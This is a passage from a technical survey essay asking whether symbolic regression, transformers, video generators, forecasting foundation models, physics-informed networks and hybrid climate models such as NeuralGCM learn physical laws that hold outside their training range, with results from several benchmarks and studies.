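| $5.5+(1-\frac{x_0}{4})^2+\sqrt{x_1+10}\,\sin\frac{x_2}{5}$ | 30.8 | 99.0 | 0 of 10 | 0.08 |
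| $\log(2x_1+1)-\log(4x_0^2+1)$ | 0.061 | 779 | 1 of 10 | 0.000003 |

SeTGAP found the right form in every run and had a lower mean error than the network on all 13 equations. The other six formula methods were much less reliable. Together, they had a lower mean error than the network in 42 of the 76 cases where they gave a result. PySR was the best of the six and had a lower mean error than the network on 9 of the 13 equations.

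PySR's average error of 779 in the last row has a standard deviation of 2,330 over the ten runs, which is what one disastrous run and nine reasonable ones would produce. The network's error on that equation hardly varied. Someone who needs a dependable prediction from a single run might well prefer the network for that equation, even though most of PySR's formulas were probably fine.

The network was also a weak baseline for some of these equations, because ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, and exponentials and sines are close to the worst case for that. The test included no network with activations that suited the target. SeTGAP's perfect record probably won't carry over to harder problems. Morales and Sheppard trained its transformer on formulas with at most seven operators, and it failed on a problem from another benchmark that needed eight. SeTGAP was also the slowest of the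 methods they compared.

A formula can extrapolate better than the network it came from because it only has to match the network inside the training range, where the network is accurate. Outside that range, its predictions depend on its own form. Cranmer and colleagues reported such a case in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They trained a graph network, which computes its answer from interactions between pairs of objects, to predict the concentration of dark matter in a simulation from the mass of nearby structures. They then used symbolic regression to replace the parts of the network with formulas. The resulting formula predicted out-of-distribution data better than the network did. This is stronger evidence than another success on a made-up equation because, unlike most benchmarks, the simulation had no short formula for this quantity built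 into it.

### Noise and sparse data

The noise in real measurements makes the true formula harder to find. Li and colleagues ran UniSymNet on equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and counted a formula as right if it differed from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor.

| Noise level | Right formula found | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.9% | 0.979 |
| 0.001 | 50.9% | 0.971 |
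| 0.01 | 44.8% | 0.968 |
| 0.1 | 28.5% | 0.960 |

At the highest noise level, UniSymNet found half as many true laws as it did without noise, but its average fit barely changed, so judging the formulas by fit alone would hardly reveal the drop.

An equation with the right form can still extrapolate badly if noise shifts a constant. In $e^{1.2x}$, changing 1.2 to 1.21 adds an error of about 1 at $x=3$ and about 83 at $x=6$. Morales and Sheppard saw this effect in their two equations with such an exponential term. For the one in the table above, 5% noise raised SeTGAP's error outside the training range from 0.3 to 231, while its error inside the range stayed below 0.2. The error of 231 was still far below the 92,900 of the neural network trained without noise.

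Ramlan and Kronberger tried to make extrapolation more reliable by adding synthetic data. In six datasets, including two on wine quality, they estimated how densely the training points filled each part of the input space and treated the sparsest 10% as the extrapolation region. They trained a "teacher" model on the real data, used it to predict the outputs for new points near that region, and then trained a "student" model on the real and synthetic points together. Each model could be a neural network, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), PySR's most accurate formula, or the formula selected by PySR's score. This gives 16 teacher-student pairings per dataset and 96 in all.

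Synthetic data improved the student's predictions in the sparse region in 52 of the 96 cases. Students that were formulas improved more often than others, in about two thirds of their cases. Neural teachers cut the score-selected formula's error by 50% on one dataset but raised it by 31% on the red wine data. The only pairing that helped on all six datasets used the most accurate formula as teacher and the score-selected formula as student, and some of those gains were tiny (0.7% for red wine). Ramlan and Kronberger suggest that the longer teacher formula picks up patterns that the shorter student would miss by itself.

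They recommend training formulas with and without synthetic data and keeping whichever does best on ordinary held-out points, because in their tests the formulas that fit those points well almost always fit the sparse region well too. This check probably works because their sparse region is at the edge of the same dataset. It wouldn't help the chemist choose between the first two enzyme formulas, which differ clearly only at concentrations well above any in the readings.

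### Language models as equation finders

Much of the recent work uses language models, and its main benchmark is LLM-SRBench (2025). One part has 111 known physics equations, rearranged to solve for a different variable. The other, LSR-Synth, now has 129 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Each of these problems combines a familiar mechanism with newly invented terms, so that a language model can't recall the whole equation, and has one test set inside the training range and another with shifted input ranges.

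Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, report the highest scores. They had GPT-5.5 attempt the benchmark's problems with 25 general numerical tools. When it failed because a tool was missing, it wrote a new one, and the collection grew to 33. They then trained a small open model to use the tools. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tested how well a program could do without a language model. Their program has a fixed list of 10 to 60 terms, depending on the number of variables. It starts with the variables, tries adding each term in turn, keeps the one that reduces the error most, and repeats this for at most five rounds.

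The table shows the share of LSR-Synth problems that each method solved inside the training range. A method solves a problem if it predicts about 95% of the test points to within 1%.

| Method | Language model in the search | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | No | 29.5% |
| LLM-SR | Yes | 41.1% |
| SR-Scientist | Yes | 63.6% |
| Fixed list of terms (Yao and colleagues) | No | 77.7% |
| Tools in a fixed order (Li and colleagues) | No | 95.4% |
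| Trained model with tools (Li and colleagues) | Yes | 96.1% |

On the shifted ranges, the trained model with tools solved 95.4%, almost as many as inside the fitted range. When Li and colleagues required every test point to be right, it did better outside the range (85.3%) than inside (79.1%). They attribute this to the scoring, which uses relative error. Even a small error is relatively large when the true value is close to zero, and the shifted ranges contain fewer such values.

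Current methods can find formulas that hold on new ranges for most of these problems, but the language model adds little during the search. The same small model solved none of the problems without tools, and running the tools in a fixed order, with no model choosing among them, did nearly as well as the full system. A language model did write many of the tools, but while practising on this benchmark, so the scores are higher than they would be on new problems. On a set of Feynman equations not used to build the tools, the system solved 63.8%, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method.

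Yao and colleagues also scored formulas much more strictly, requiring an almost exact match both inside and outside the training range. Formulas built from their fixed list of terms passed on 39.5% of the problems. Formulas built from terms proposed by a language model passed on 13.8%, and on 6.6% when the researchers hid the variables' names and the subject. Adding the language model's terms to the fixed list made no real difference.

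If a language model recovers fewer equations when names are hidden, it may have been using the names to apply useful knowledge or just to recall equations it had seen. *LLM-ACES* (2026) found what looks like recall in an older set of 63 systems of equations, many of them well known. A language model recovered 17 of them exactly with the names, but only 2 without them. Rearranging known equations makes recall less likely but still possible, because a transformed equation can keep a recognisable shape (*A-SR*, 2026).

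NewtonBench goes further by changing the laws themselves. For example, gravity might fall off with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which an agent chooses its own experiments to work out an altered law.

A newer benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, applies the idea to 118 problems from current research. For each problem, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, added new terms to a published formula and built a simulator of the altered law with realistic noise. Fourteen language models could query the simulator and run Python. GPT-6 did best, recovering the complete altered law in 42% of the problems. The average over all models was 12% to 13%, whether or not the models could recite the published formula beforehand. Knowing the formula did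 help them recover the published part of the law, which they did 92% of the time on problems where every model knew it and 61% where none did. In the Beer–Lambert problem, about the absorption of light, all fourteen models found the textbook law but missed what had been added to it.

An agent that stops at the textbook law in such a case has a readable world model that is wrong wherever the extra terms matter. The error may not show in how well the law fits the data. In a companion test on real data, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem. The better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid one only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

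### How much depends on finding the true form

In the test by Morales and Sheppard, PySR beat the network outside the fitted range more often on equations whose right form it usually found. Of the six equations where it found the right form in at least seven of ten runs, its mean error outside the range was lower than the network's on five. Of the six where it found the right form in at most two runs, its error was lower on three. A wrong formula can still do well if it happens to have roughly the right shape, as PySR's did for the sum of two fractions in the table. With only six equations in each group, these results give only a rough estimate of how much finding the right form helps.

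*Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) says that a formula found by symbolic regression may extrapolate more reliably if it captures even an approximation of the true physics, but can fail dramatically if it doesn't.

The benchmarks make the right form unusually easy to find, because their data come from short formulas made of common functions, and the search uses those same functions. Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing exponentials, logarithms, sines, roots and free powers from the search's list, which left only whole-number powers and products. The share of problems that passed the strict test both inside and outside the range fell from 39.5% to 4.7%. Adding a language model's proposals raised it to 16.7%, so language models are useful when the list has gaps, though in a new field nobody knows in advance whether it does.

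Real data are a harder test, since there may be no short true formula to find. In the companion test by Huang and colleagues, a score of 50 means that a formula predicts held-out data as well as the best published one. The held-out data included wider input ranges, later periods and materials absent from training, though some problems tested only interpolation. GPT-6 scored 51.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.9, so the best language models' formulas predicted roughly as well as the published ones. The benchmark has no neural baseline, so it does not show whether a network trained on the same measurements would have predicted the new conditions better than either set of formulas.

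## Do large neural networks learn the underlying law when trained to predict?

A network that predicts well might contain the underlying law in its weights, even if nobody can read it. It could then extrapolate as well as the written formula. But accurate predictions don't prove that it contains the law. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted where the planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses, without knowing the law of force from which Isaac Newton later derived them. Newton's law also covers falling stones and tides.

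*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. A foundation model is a large network trained once on a lot of data and then adapted to many tasks.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens, the discrete symbols that language models work with. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Over a 100-step rollout, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

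Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. A network that had found this law should need few examples to output forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned theirs (trained it further) on our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the positions, and its predictions for the other positions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each, and used PySR to look for a formula in its predictions for other systems. They did this five times, with a different random sample of 1,000 points each time:

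| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. PySR recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was given the predictions of a simple method, which predicted each force from the two known cases with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. The data and PySR's search therefore don't explain the wrong formulas.

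The five formulas in the table are unrelated, which suggests that the network's predictions follow no short law. Vafa and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table doesn't support this, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems, and PySR returns some formula whatever the input. The result also held in a simpler setting with two bodies of similar mass, where the search returned $m_1/e^r$.

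The team also gave three leading language models of 2025 the orbits of five planets, with ten known forces for each, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, but the team had not told the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

### The inductive bias probe

The team also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, because a network can fail at a single task, such as predicting forces, for incidental reasons. Data alone never determine how a learner extrapolates, so the way a network extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias.

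The simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay. The network trains on long lists of legal moves and never receives the positions. "Right, left" and "stay, stay" both leave the walker at the start, so a network that has learned the positions should treat the two lists alike. To test this, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, and record its predictions for other lists. They repeat the test with 100 different labellings.

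Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that a list $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's prediction after fine-tuning on data set $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{respecting states} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing states} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that gives every list the same label respects states perfectly but does not distinguish between them.

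All the networks tested always produced legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

On the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the tiles, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. A transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on millions of games had not given the network a bias towards the true board. The trained network was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal next moves, which were all it had needed for its training task. It had still learned a lot about the board, and after fine-tuning it was 96% accurate at predicting whether black or white had more tiles, compared with 75% for the network without Othello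 training.

In the orbit test, the state is continuous (masses, relative positions and velocities), so the probe checks whether predictions are more alike for similar states than for dissimilar ones. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn their order from data. The team searched the original network's embeddings for a direction along which the bins line up by coordinate. The best fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy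 clouds. A network without a reliable map of space can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

To find out what improves the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the shortfall from a perfect map was

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, doubling the data cuts the shortfall by 55%, and halving the number of bins cuts it by 60%. So at small scale, halving the bins helped only slightly more than doubling the data. But with 7,000 bins, as in the original experiment, the gains from more data slowed as the dataset grew towards 100 million tokens, whereas cutting the bins to 128 improved the map dramatically. Fewer bins make the predictions coarser. If 128 bins had to cover the range of the original experiment, each would span 0.78 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

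Liu and colleagues dropped the bins and gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it didn't have to learn which positions were close together. Vafa's team had tried this too, but got better results with bins. One likely reason is that bins limit the growth of errors in a rollout by restricting each prediction to a fixed grid. Without bins, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than bins at every amount of data they tried.

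This network learned ellipses when it could use 100 past positions. Linear probes (weighted sums of its internal activations) recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the network could use only two past positions, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

The reason becomes clear when we write Newtonian motion in small time steps:

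$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $a$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The terms $2r_t - r_{t-1}$ continue the motion in a straight line. A network given only two positions can easily learn that part, which leaves $a$ to be learned. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

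### How much physics do these choices add?

Using ordinary coordinates builds in only the assumption that nearby points in space are similar, and training with noise builds in nothing about gravity. Limiting the context to two positions builds in a much stronger assumption, that position and velocity determine what happens next, which is a central idea of Newton's mechanics. The network still has to learn how the force depends on distance.

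The researchers also knew which law they were looking for. Longer contexts gave lower prediction errors, so anyone who chose the context length by accuracy would have ended up with the ellipses. Their data were also simpler than those of Vafa's team, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. In the original data, stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. A network limited to two positions could not have determined a star's mass from those data, because measuring an acceleration takes three positions.

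A linear probe shows that the force can be computed from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of fine-tuning on forces or test orbits outside the training range. They speculate that the Newtonian network would extrapolate better. The experiment does show that a standard transformer can learn to represent a force law without being given the formula.

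### Video generators

Video generators have to find the objects in the pixels before they can apply any law to them. In 2024 tests by Kang and colleagues, the generators made large speed errors outside the training range, and using 100 times more data and networks up to 14 times larger did not consistently reduce those errors.

The networks seemed to copy the most similar training clip. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction mid-clip. After training on red balls and blue squares, it turned every blue ball into a square and every red square into a ball across 1,400 tests.

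These networks were trained from scratch on one kind of simple clip, but Li and colleagues' 2026 study of swinging lamps used six generators already trained on general video. The researchers trained these generators further on 5,206 clips in which an earthquake shakes the ceiling, using the standard training objective and no physical equations. The lamps in these clips had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. When the best generator, Wan, was tested on lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the lengths implied by the timing of its swings had a median error of at most 6.3%. Copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of 14% to 17%. The researchers also halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, which never happened in the training clips, and Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

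Five of the six generators also learned that wider swings take longer, although this effect made up less than 1% of the motion in the training clips. Brief events were harder to learn. After Wan was trained to animate a block rocking on the floor, the block in its videos lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost on impact.

This is better evidence of a learned law than anything in the 2024 tests, but the extrapolation was modest. The general video probably also contained many swinging objects, so the test lamps, though outside the range of the 5,206 clips, may have been within the range of everything the generators were trained on.

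Other recent tests still find basic errors. In *Motion Without State* (2026), generated balls reached 49 barriers taller than their release height and crossed 43 of them, though a real ball would lack the energy to cross any. *Principia* (2026) describes a generated video in which springs push two blocks of different masses and the blocks travel similar distances.

A generator's internal activations can contain more physical information than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators in reverse on existing videos and applied linear probes to the activations. For an earlier, smaller version of Wan, the probes told possible from impossible events 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For clips of thrown balls from the 2024 tests, they recovered the starting position almost perfectly in all three generators, and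 the starting velocity with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88. But a network can represent a ball's position and velocity correctly and still move the ball wrongly. Added noise also did the most damage to the physical plausibility of new videos in different layers from those where the probes worked best, so the network may not use the information that the probes can read.

### Forecasters that copy the past

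Time-series foundation models work with plain numbers instead of pixels. After training on up to hundreds of billions of data points from many fields, they forecast a new series from its recent past without further training. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) tested them on 135 chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Their forecasts were competitive with those of networks trained on the specific system, especially when data were scarce.

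Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, showed that this success doesn't require knowledge of the underlying equations. Their program takes the last few points of a series, finds the most similar earlier stretch and copies whatever followed it. On the same 135 systems, it beat all the foundation models they tested, including Chronos, TimesFM and DynaMix, the last of which was trained specifically on chaotic systems. It was better both at forecasting individual values and at reproducing the long-run pattern. Chronos often forecasts by copying in this way too.

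Copying works here because these chaotic systems keep returning close to earlier states. It can only predict values that have already occurred in the series, so it cannot extrapolate beyond the range of the recent past. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a law.

TimesFM and another model, Time-MoE, fail differently. Their forecasts flatten towards the average, which Zhang and Gilpin attribute to training on squared error. If a series is equally likely to be at 1 or −1, a forecast of 0 has the lowest expected squared error, even though the series is never at 0. Chronos, which is trained to predict the probabilities of different outcomes, is better at continuing the oscillations.

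Results from 2026 are mixed. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) used linear probes on nine networks to identify which of thirteen kinds of law had generated a series. Seven of the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, recognising the kind of law is easier than using it to forecast. In *LASS-ODE* (2026), a network structured around differential equations had an error thousands of times lower than TimesFM and Chronos on one family of equations, but it had trained on that family, while TimesFM and Chronos were general-purpose forecasters.

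Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, built networks that fit a small one-step predictor to the recent past of each new system, then run it forward to make the forecast. They trained these networks on easier versions of each system and tested them on harder ones. In one test, a substance spreads out while a current carries it along. A predictor with only 17 parameters converged on the true ratio between the two effects in conditions outside the training range, and its error fell almost to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The predictor's design suits this problem unusually well because it breaks the substance's distribution into waves, and in this equation each wave changes by a constant factor at every step. Even so, fitting the predictor from random starting values failed.

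### Networks or training set-ups?

Neural networks can sometimes learn laws from prediction, since changing the coordinates and context length led a transformer to represent forces. Most of the failures above depend on training choices, such as how to encode positions, how much of the past to supply, how varied the data are and which error to minimise. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) likewise attributes world models' failure to learn faithful dynamics to current training objectives. The successes are also limited. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) calls the current models "conditional rather than universal generalists", because their performance depends so much on the physical conditions.

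Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to which set-up has worked. Li and colleagues trained two networks on the lamp clips without a pretrained generator. On validation clips, the networks' errors were about half of Wan's. But in 36 tests with unusually short or long lamps, each network's lamps moved in line with a length beyond the training range in at most 18, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three lamps, both networks merged them into one, because every training clip had shown a single lamp in the centre.

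A developer who picked the network with the lowest validation error would have chosen one of these two, just as choosing by accuracy would have favoured ellipses over forces in the orbit experiment. Symbolic regression has the same problem, but a person can read the candidate formulas, see where their predictions differ, and decide what to measure next. With networks, the developer has to find where the predictions differ by trial and error, or already know the law well enough to test for it.

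## What does building known physics into a neural network add?

The networks in the orbit and lamp experiments had to learn the law from their data. Engineers usually know part of the law already and can build that part in, hoping it will hold beyond the range of the data. They can put the physics in the network's loss, in its structure, or in a program around it. Where they put it determines what stays true in new conditions.

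### Loss, structure or surrounding program

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) has the known equation in its loss. Take a thin rod of length 1 with both ends in ice. Its temperature $u(x,t)$ at position $x$ and time $t$ follows the heat equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how fast heat spreads. The network takes in $x$ and $t$ and outputs a temperature $u_\theta(x,t)$. Training minimises

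$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(u_\theta(x_i,t_i)-u_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\left(\frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t}-\kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 u_\theta}{\partial x^2}\right)^2$$

The first sum covers points where we know the temperature $u_i$, perhaps only at the start and at the two ends. The bracket in the second sum is the residual, the amount by which the network's output violates the equation. The derivatives come from the network, so computing the residual requires no measurements and the engineer can penalise it at any point.

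A Hamiltonian network, which Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski introduced in 2019, has the physics in its structure. In mechanics without friction, one function $H(q,p)$ of position $q$ and momentum $p$, the energy, determines the whole motion:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

The network learns $H$, and a solver derives the motion from its slopes. Whatever the weights are, the learned energy stays constant, because

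$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

Building in energy conservation helps in long rollouts. If an ordinary network adds 0.1% to a pendulum's energy on every swing, the energy grows 2.7-fold after a thousand swings. A Hamiltonian network avoids this drift, apart from small errors in the solver. But the energy function it conserves is learned, and may be wrong. For example, a network trained on ten-degree swings can conserve energy at 90 degrees and still have the wrong energy function there. It also can't represent friction unless someone adds a term for it.

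A hybrid model keeps the known equations as ordinary code and learns only the missing terms:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(s,a) + g_\theta(s,a)$$

For the falling ball, $f_{\text{known}}$ could model gravity and the push, while $g_\theta$ learns the air resistance. In new conditions, only the learned drag term can be wrong. That error can still be large, because drag strongly affects the ball's motion in a long enough fall.

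### Solving an equation is not extrapolating

Suppose the rod's initial temperature is $\sin(\pi x)$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. The exact solution is $e^{-0.1\pi^2 t}\sin(\pi x)$, so the middle of the rod cools from 1 at $t=0$ to 0.61 at $t=0.5$ and 0.37 at $t=1$.

A PINN can be given a rod's starting temperatures and the conditions at its ends, and penalised for any residual up to $t=1$. It has no measurements from inside the rod after the start. Yet if its residual is zero throughout and it matches the starting temperatures and end conditions, its predictions must be right, because the heat equation has only one such solution. Good predictions at $t=1$ then show that training solved the equation, as a conventional solver would, and are little evidence about extrapolation.

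Now stop the penalty at $t=0.5$ and consider

$$u = e^{-0.1\pi^2 t}\sin(\pi x) + c\,\max(0,\,t-0.5)^3\sin(\pi x)$$

For every $c$, this function has the correct initial temperatures and the correct temperatures at both ends of the rod, and it satisfies the heat equation exactly up to $t=0.5$, so its loss is zero. But with $c=4$, the middle of the rod warms up again, reaching 0.87 at $t=1$, even though the rod is losing heat to ice at both ends. Only the network's inductive bias can rule this out, as with the extra term in the formula for the falling ball.

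A conventional solver avoids this problem because it contains the rule for one short step and can repeat it indefinitely. A standard PINN instead represents the solution to one problem as a function of position and time. It needs new training for each new starting temperature, so by itself it is not a world model.

### How PINNs behave past the enforced period

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested these networks on four equations, enforcing each equation up to $t=0.5$ and measuring the error up to $t=1$. Two of the equations describe diffusion, one with an added reaction. The other two are Burgers' equation, in which a wave steepens into a front, and the Allen–Cahn equation, in which a material separates into two phases. The networks had four layers of 50 tanh units each.

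All four networks were almost exact inside the enforced period. Outside it, the average error for Burgers' equation rose from 0.003 to 0.53, while the diffusion-reaction network stayed close to the true solution even at $t=1$. For every equation, the error grew exponentially after the penalty stopped. Once a network was accurate inside the period, adding layers, units, sample points or training time made no difference outside it. The heat example suggests why more sample points didn't help, since no number of points before $t=0.5$ can determine $c$.

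The best predictor of success was the solution's Fourier spectrum, the mix of long and short waves that add up to the temperature profile (or its equivalent) at a given moment. In both diffusion problems the waves faded together, so the mix stayed the same. In the other two the mix shifted over time. Earlier researchers had blamed the short waves themselves, so Fesser and colleagues built an equation with the solution

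$$u(x,t) = e^{-t}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\sin(jx)}{j}$$

where a larger $K$ adds shorter waves. PINNs extrapolated it well even with $K=20$, although the larger values of $K$ needed larger networks. Networks designed to learn short waves did no better than the standard one on Burgers' equation, with errors of 0.54 to 0.80.

These successes are less impressive than they look, because the solutions change gently over the test period. In each, time enters only through the factor $e^{-t}$, which falls from 0.61 to 0.37, and even the tangent line at $t=0.5$ would reach 0.30. When the researchers made the solution fade faster, the error rose. A plain network fitted to the same solutions might have continued them about as well, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much the equation contributed.

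Transfer learning reduced extrapolation error on Burgers' equation. The researchers trained a network on three versions of the equation with different viscosities, then froze all but its last layer and trained that layer on a fourth viscosity. This cut the error by 82% on average, but the first stage had already covered the later period for the three related equations. When both stages stopped at $t=0.5$, the cut was 51%, which is the better measure of extrapolation in time. In both cases, the training loss within the period where the equation was enforced rose more than tenfold.

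### A hybrid in a warmer climate

The largest tests of hybrid models come from climate science. A general circulation model, the standard tool for predicting weather and climate, divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for how air and heat move between them. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so scientists approximate their average effect with formulas, which they tune by hand to past data.

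*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) replaced those formulas with a neural network. Its model, NeuralGCM, keeps a "dynamical core" of explicit equations for large-scale air movement, gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network takes one vertical column of air at a time and outputs how fast clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion are changing it. The solver adds these rates to those from the equations and computes the next state of the atmosphere. Because the solver is differentiable, training can adjust the network based on errors in a forecast of several days, accounting for the network's effects on the air flow. The model was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

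Building in physical equations seems to help with mild distribution shifts. A version of NeuralGCM, which combines such equations with a neural network, trained only on data from before 2000 and kept most of its skill when forecasting weather from the following 21 years. GraphCast, a purely neural model, lost a few percent of its accuracy within five years of the end of its training data, while a NeuralGCM version with the same cut-off date showed little change.

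To test a larger shift, the team raised sea surface temperatures everywhere by 1, 2 or 4 degrees and simulated 34 years, with eight runs at each level. Six runs stayed stable at 1 degree, six at 2 degrees and four at 4 degrees. At 1 and 2 degrees, the pattern of warming broadly matched that of a physics-based model, with extra warming near the poles and high up in the troposphere (the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere). At 4 degrees, the pattern differed so much that Kochkov and colleagues consider it unrealistic. The temperature also drifted over the years in all the warmed runs, most strongly at 4 degrees.

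These comparisons used one run per warming level. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer version of NeuralGCM in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They did three 36-year runs per level and compared the results with those of seven physics-based models. The table gives the response per degree of ocean warming.

| Response per degree | Physics-based models, 4 degrees | NeuralGCM, 2 degrees | NeuralGCM, 4 degrees |
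|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of air near the surface | 1.05 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 0.75 degrees |
| Increase in precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

NeuralGCM's shortfall in warming grows with the shift. Chen and colleagues average its two temperature figures, get 0.86, and describe this as a close match, but the average obscures that trend. When the oceans are 4 degrees warmer, the air warms by 3.0 degrees in NeuralGCM and by 4.2 in the physics-based models. The team expected some shortfall, because NeuralGCM lacks feedbacks from the land. But air temperature should be one of the easier quantities to get right, since the experimenters set the sea temperature and the sea covers about 70% of the planet.

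The errors are worse higher up. In NeuralGCM, the tropical lower stratosphere cools far too much when the sea warms. The stratosphere also cooled in the training data while the seas warmed, but mainly because carbon dioxide was rising and ozone was declining. The network received neither as an input. Chen and colleagues think it learned the correlation with sea temperature instead, so the cooling is "likely nonphysical".

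NeuralGCM also gets changes in the winds wrong. In the physics-based models, the westerly jet in each hemisphere moves towards the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming. NeuralGCM's northern jet shows no significant shift, and its southern jet moves 0.64 degrees towards the equator. The model also fails to weaken the tropical circulation, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its learned treatment of convection, the rising of warm, moist air. So a model can get the global averages roughly right in a new climate while misplacing the winds that shape regional weather.

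### Do purely neural models do worse?

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models on the same task. The models were trained on ERA5 data, in nearly all cases only up to 2014, and then simulated a world with seas 2 or 4 degrees warmer. A higher-resolution version of NeuralGCM came fairly close to a physics-based model in surface temperature, including the extra warming over land. In two purely neural models, the land warmed no more than the sea. In another three, the air over the sea warmed too little and the land cooled, which is implausible.

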